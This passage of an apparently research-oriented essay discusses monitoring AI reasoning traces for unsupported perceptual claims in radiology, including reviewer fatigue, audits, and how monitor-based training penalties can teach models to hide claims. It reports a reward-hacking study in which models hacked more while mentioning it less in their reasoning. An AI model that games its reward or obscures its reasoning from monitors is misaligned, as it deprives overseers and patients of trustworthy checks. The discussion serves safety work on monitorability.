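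If the clinic can't keep a recording, it can at least log which file the model received, when the clinic deleted it, and what each reviewer could access. It can also store a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file that doesn't preserve anything the patient said. If another copy turns up later, reviewers can use the code to check whether it is the same recording.

### Whether reviewers would ignore the flags

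A monitor that flagged every perceptual claim would soon overwhelm the people who check its flags. If each of 1,000 X-ray traces contained ten such claims, they would have 10,000 flags to check. In a related discussion of agents that exploit flaws in their training tasks, OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* argues that having people watch for unintended behaviour is "unlikely to scale" as AI systems become more complex and more widely used.

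Flagging only the decisive claims greatly reduces the reviewer's workload. In the nodule example, it leaves 140 flags, 95 of which point to a real error. Since about two in three flags reveal a mistake, a radiologist has good reason to keep opening them.

This changes as the model improves. If it invents nodules in 1% of clear X-rays instead of 10%, there are about 55 flagged claims, and only about one in six is wrong. Reviewers may then start approving flagged claims without looking, just as the remaining errors become harder to anticipate. The hospital could then accept nodule claims when the next step is a CT scan, keep checking those that lead to surgery, and use random audits to detect whether the model gets worse.

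The second readers in Sossavi and colleagues' study faced many false alarms and also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly flagged. But the researchers did not vary the number of flags, so the readers might have dismissed those cancers even with fewer false alarms. To measure how often its own reviewers dismiss correct flags, a hospital could plant reasoning traces with known errors among the flagged ones and count how many the reviewers catch.

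An AI monitor can do the sorting, record checks and reruns, which leaves people more time to open images. That helps only if the flags left for them are specific. A radiologist can act on "check whether there is a nodule of about 9 mm", but "this trace contains unverified visual claims" applies to nearly every trace.

### Whether penalties would teach models to hide claims

A developer could also train a model on the monitor's verdicts, penalising it whenever its trace contains an unsupported perceptual claim. The model might then learn to leave such claims out of its trace while still guessing what the image or audio contains.

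Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a related case involving *reward hacking*, in which a model earns its training reward through a shortcut instead of doing the intended task. To estimate what happens when training puts pressure on a model's written reasoning, Google analysed a small run it had already carried out. The run was "not part of any production model", so its results do not describe Argon's own training.

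| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Features of the solutions associated with reward hacking | Up 26% |
| Terms related to hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

The 61% fall is in how often the model used certain terms, not in how often it took shortcuts. If the number of hacks rose by 26%, in line with the features in the solutions, every 100 hacks at the start would become 126 by the end. Hacks the model didn't mention would rise from about 11 to 46, while those it discussed would fall only from 89 to 80. A monitor that searched for suspicious words would have reported a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

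In a comparable run, Google hid the reasoning, presumably from whatever was grading the model. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which Google treats as evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in the other run.

The run was about shortcuts, not descriptions of images, but similar pressure could plausibly affect claims about what a model perceives. A model could recommend a CT scan without mentioning a nodule, or replace "a 9 mm nodule" with "a subtle abnormality". Fewer claims would then count as unsupported, and a radiologist would have less to check.

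Avoiding such pressure may not be enough. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) trained models on maths, formal proofs and programming. On the maths and proof tasks, monitors became much less accurate even when training rewarded only task success, and their accuracy fell faster when training added pressure from a monitor. Hacking increased more slowly under that pressure, but the models still learned to hack and to obscure it in their reasoning.

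The researchers had more success with a reward based on mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. It kept the reasoning monitorable and prevented hacking. But a reasoning trace can be informative about a model's answer and still misdescribe an X-ray, so this reward would not replace checking the trace against the image.

Korbak and colleagues' *Chain of Thought Monitorability* recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect the ability to monitor reasoning. For perceptual claims, one precaution is to use a text-only monitor's verdicts to decide which X-rays to open, and to keep those verdicts out of training. When developers know what an image contains, they can still train models to make fewer false claims about it. Ahmed and colleagues did this by teaching models to decline questions with blank or wrong images. They had chosen the images,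 so they knew which response was correct without judging how convincing the reasoning sounded.
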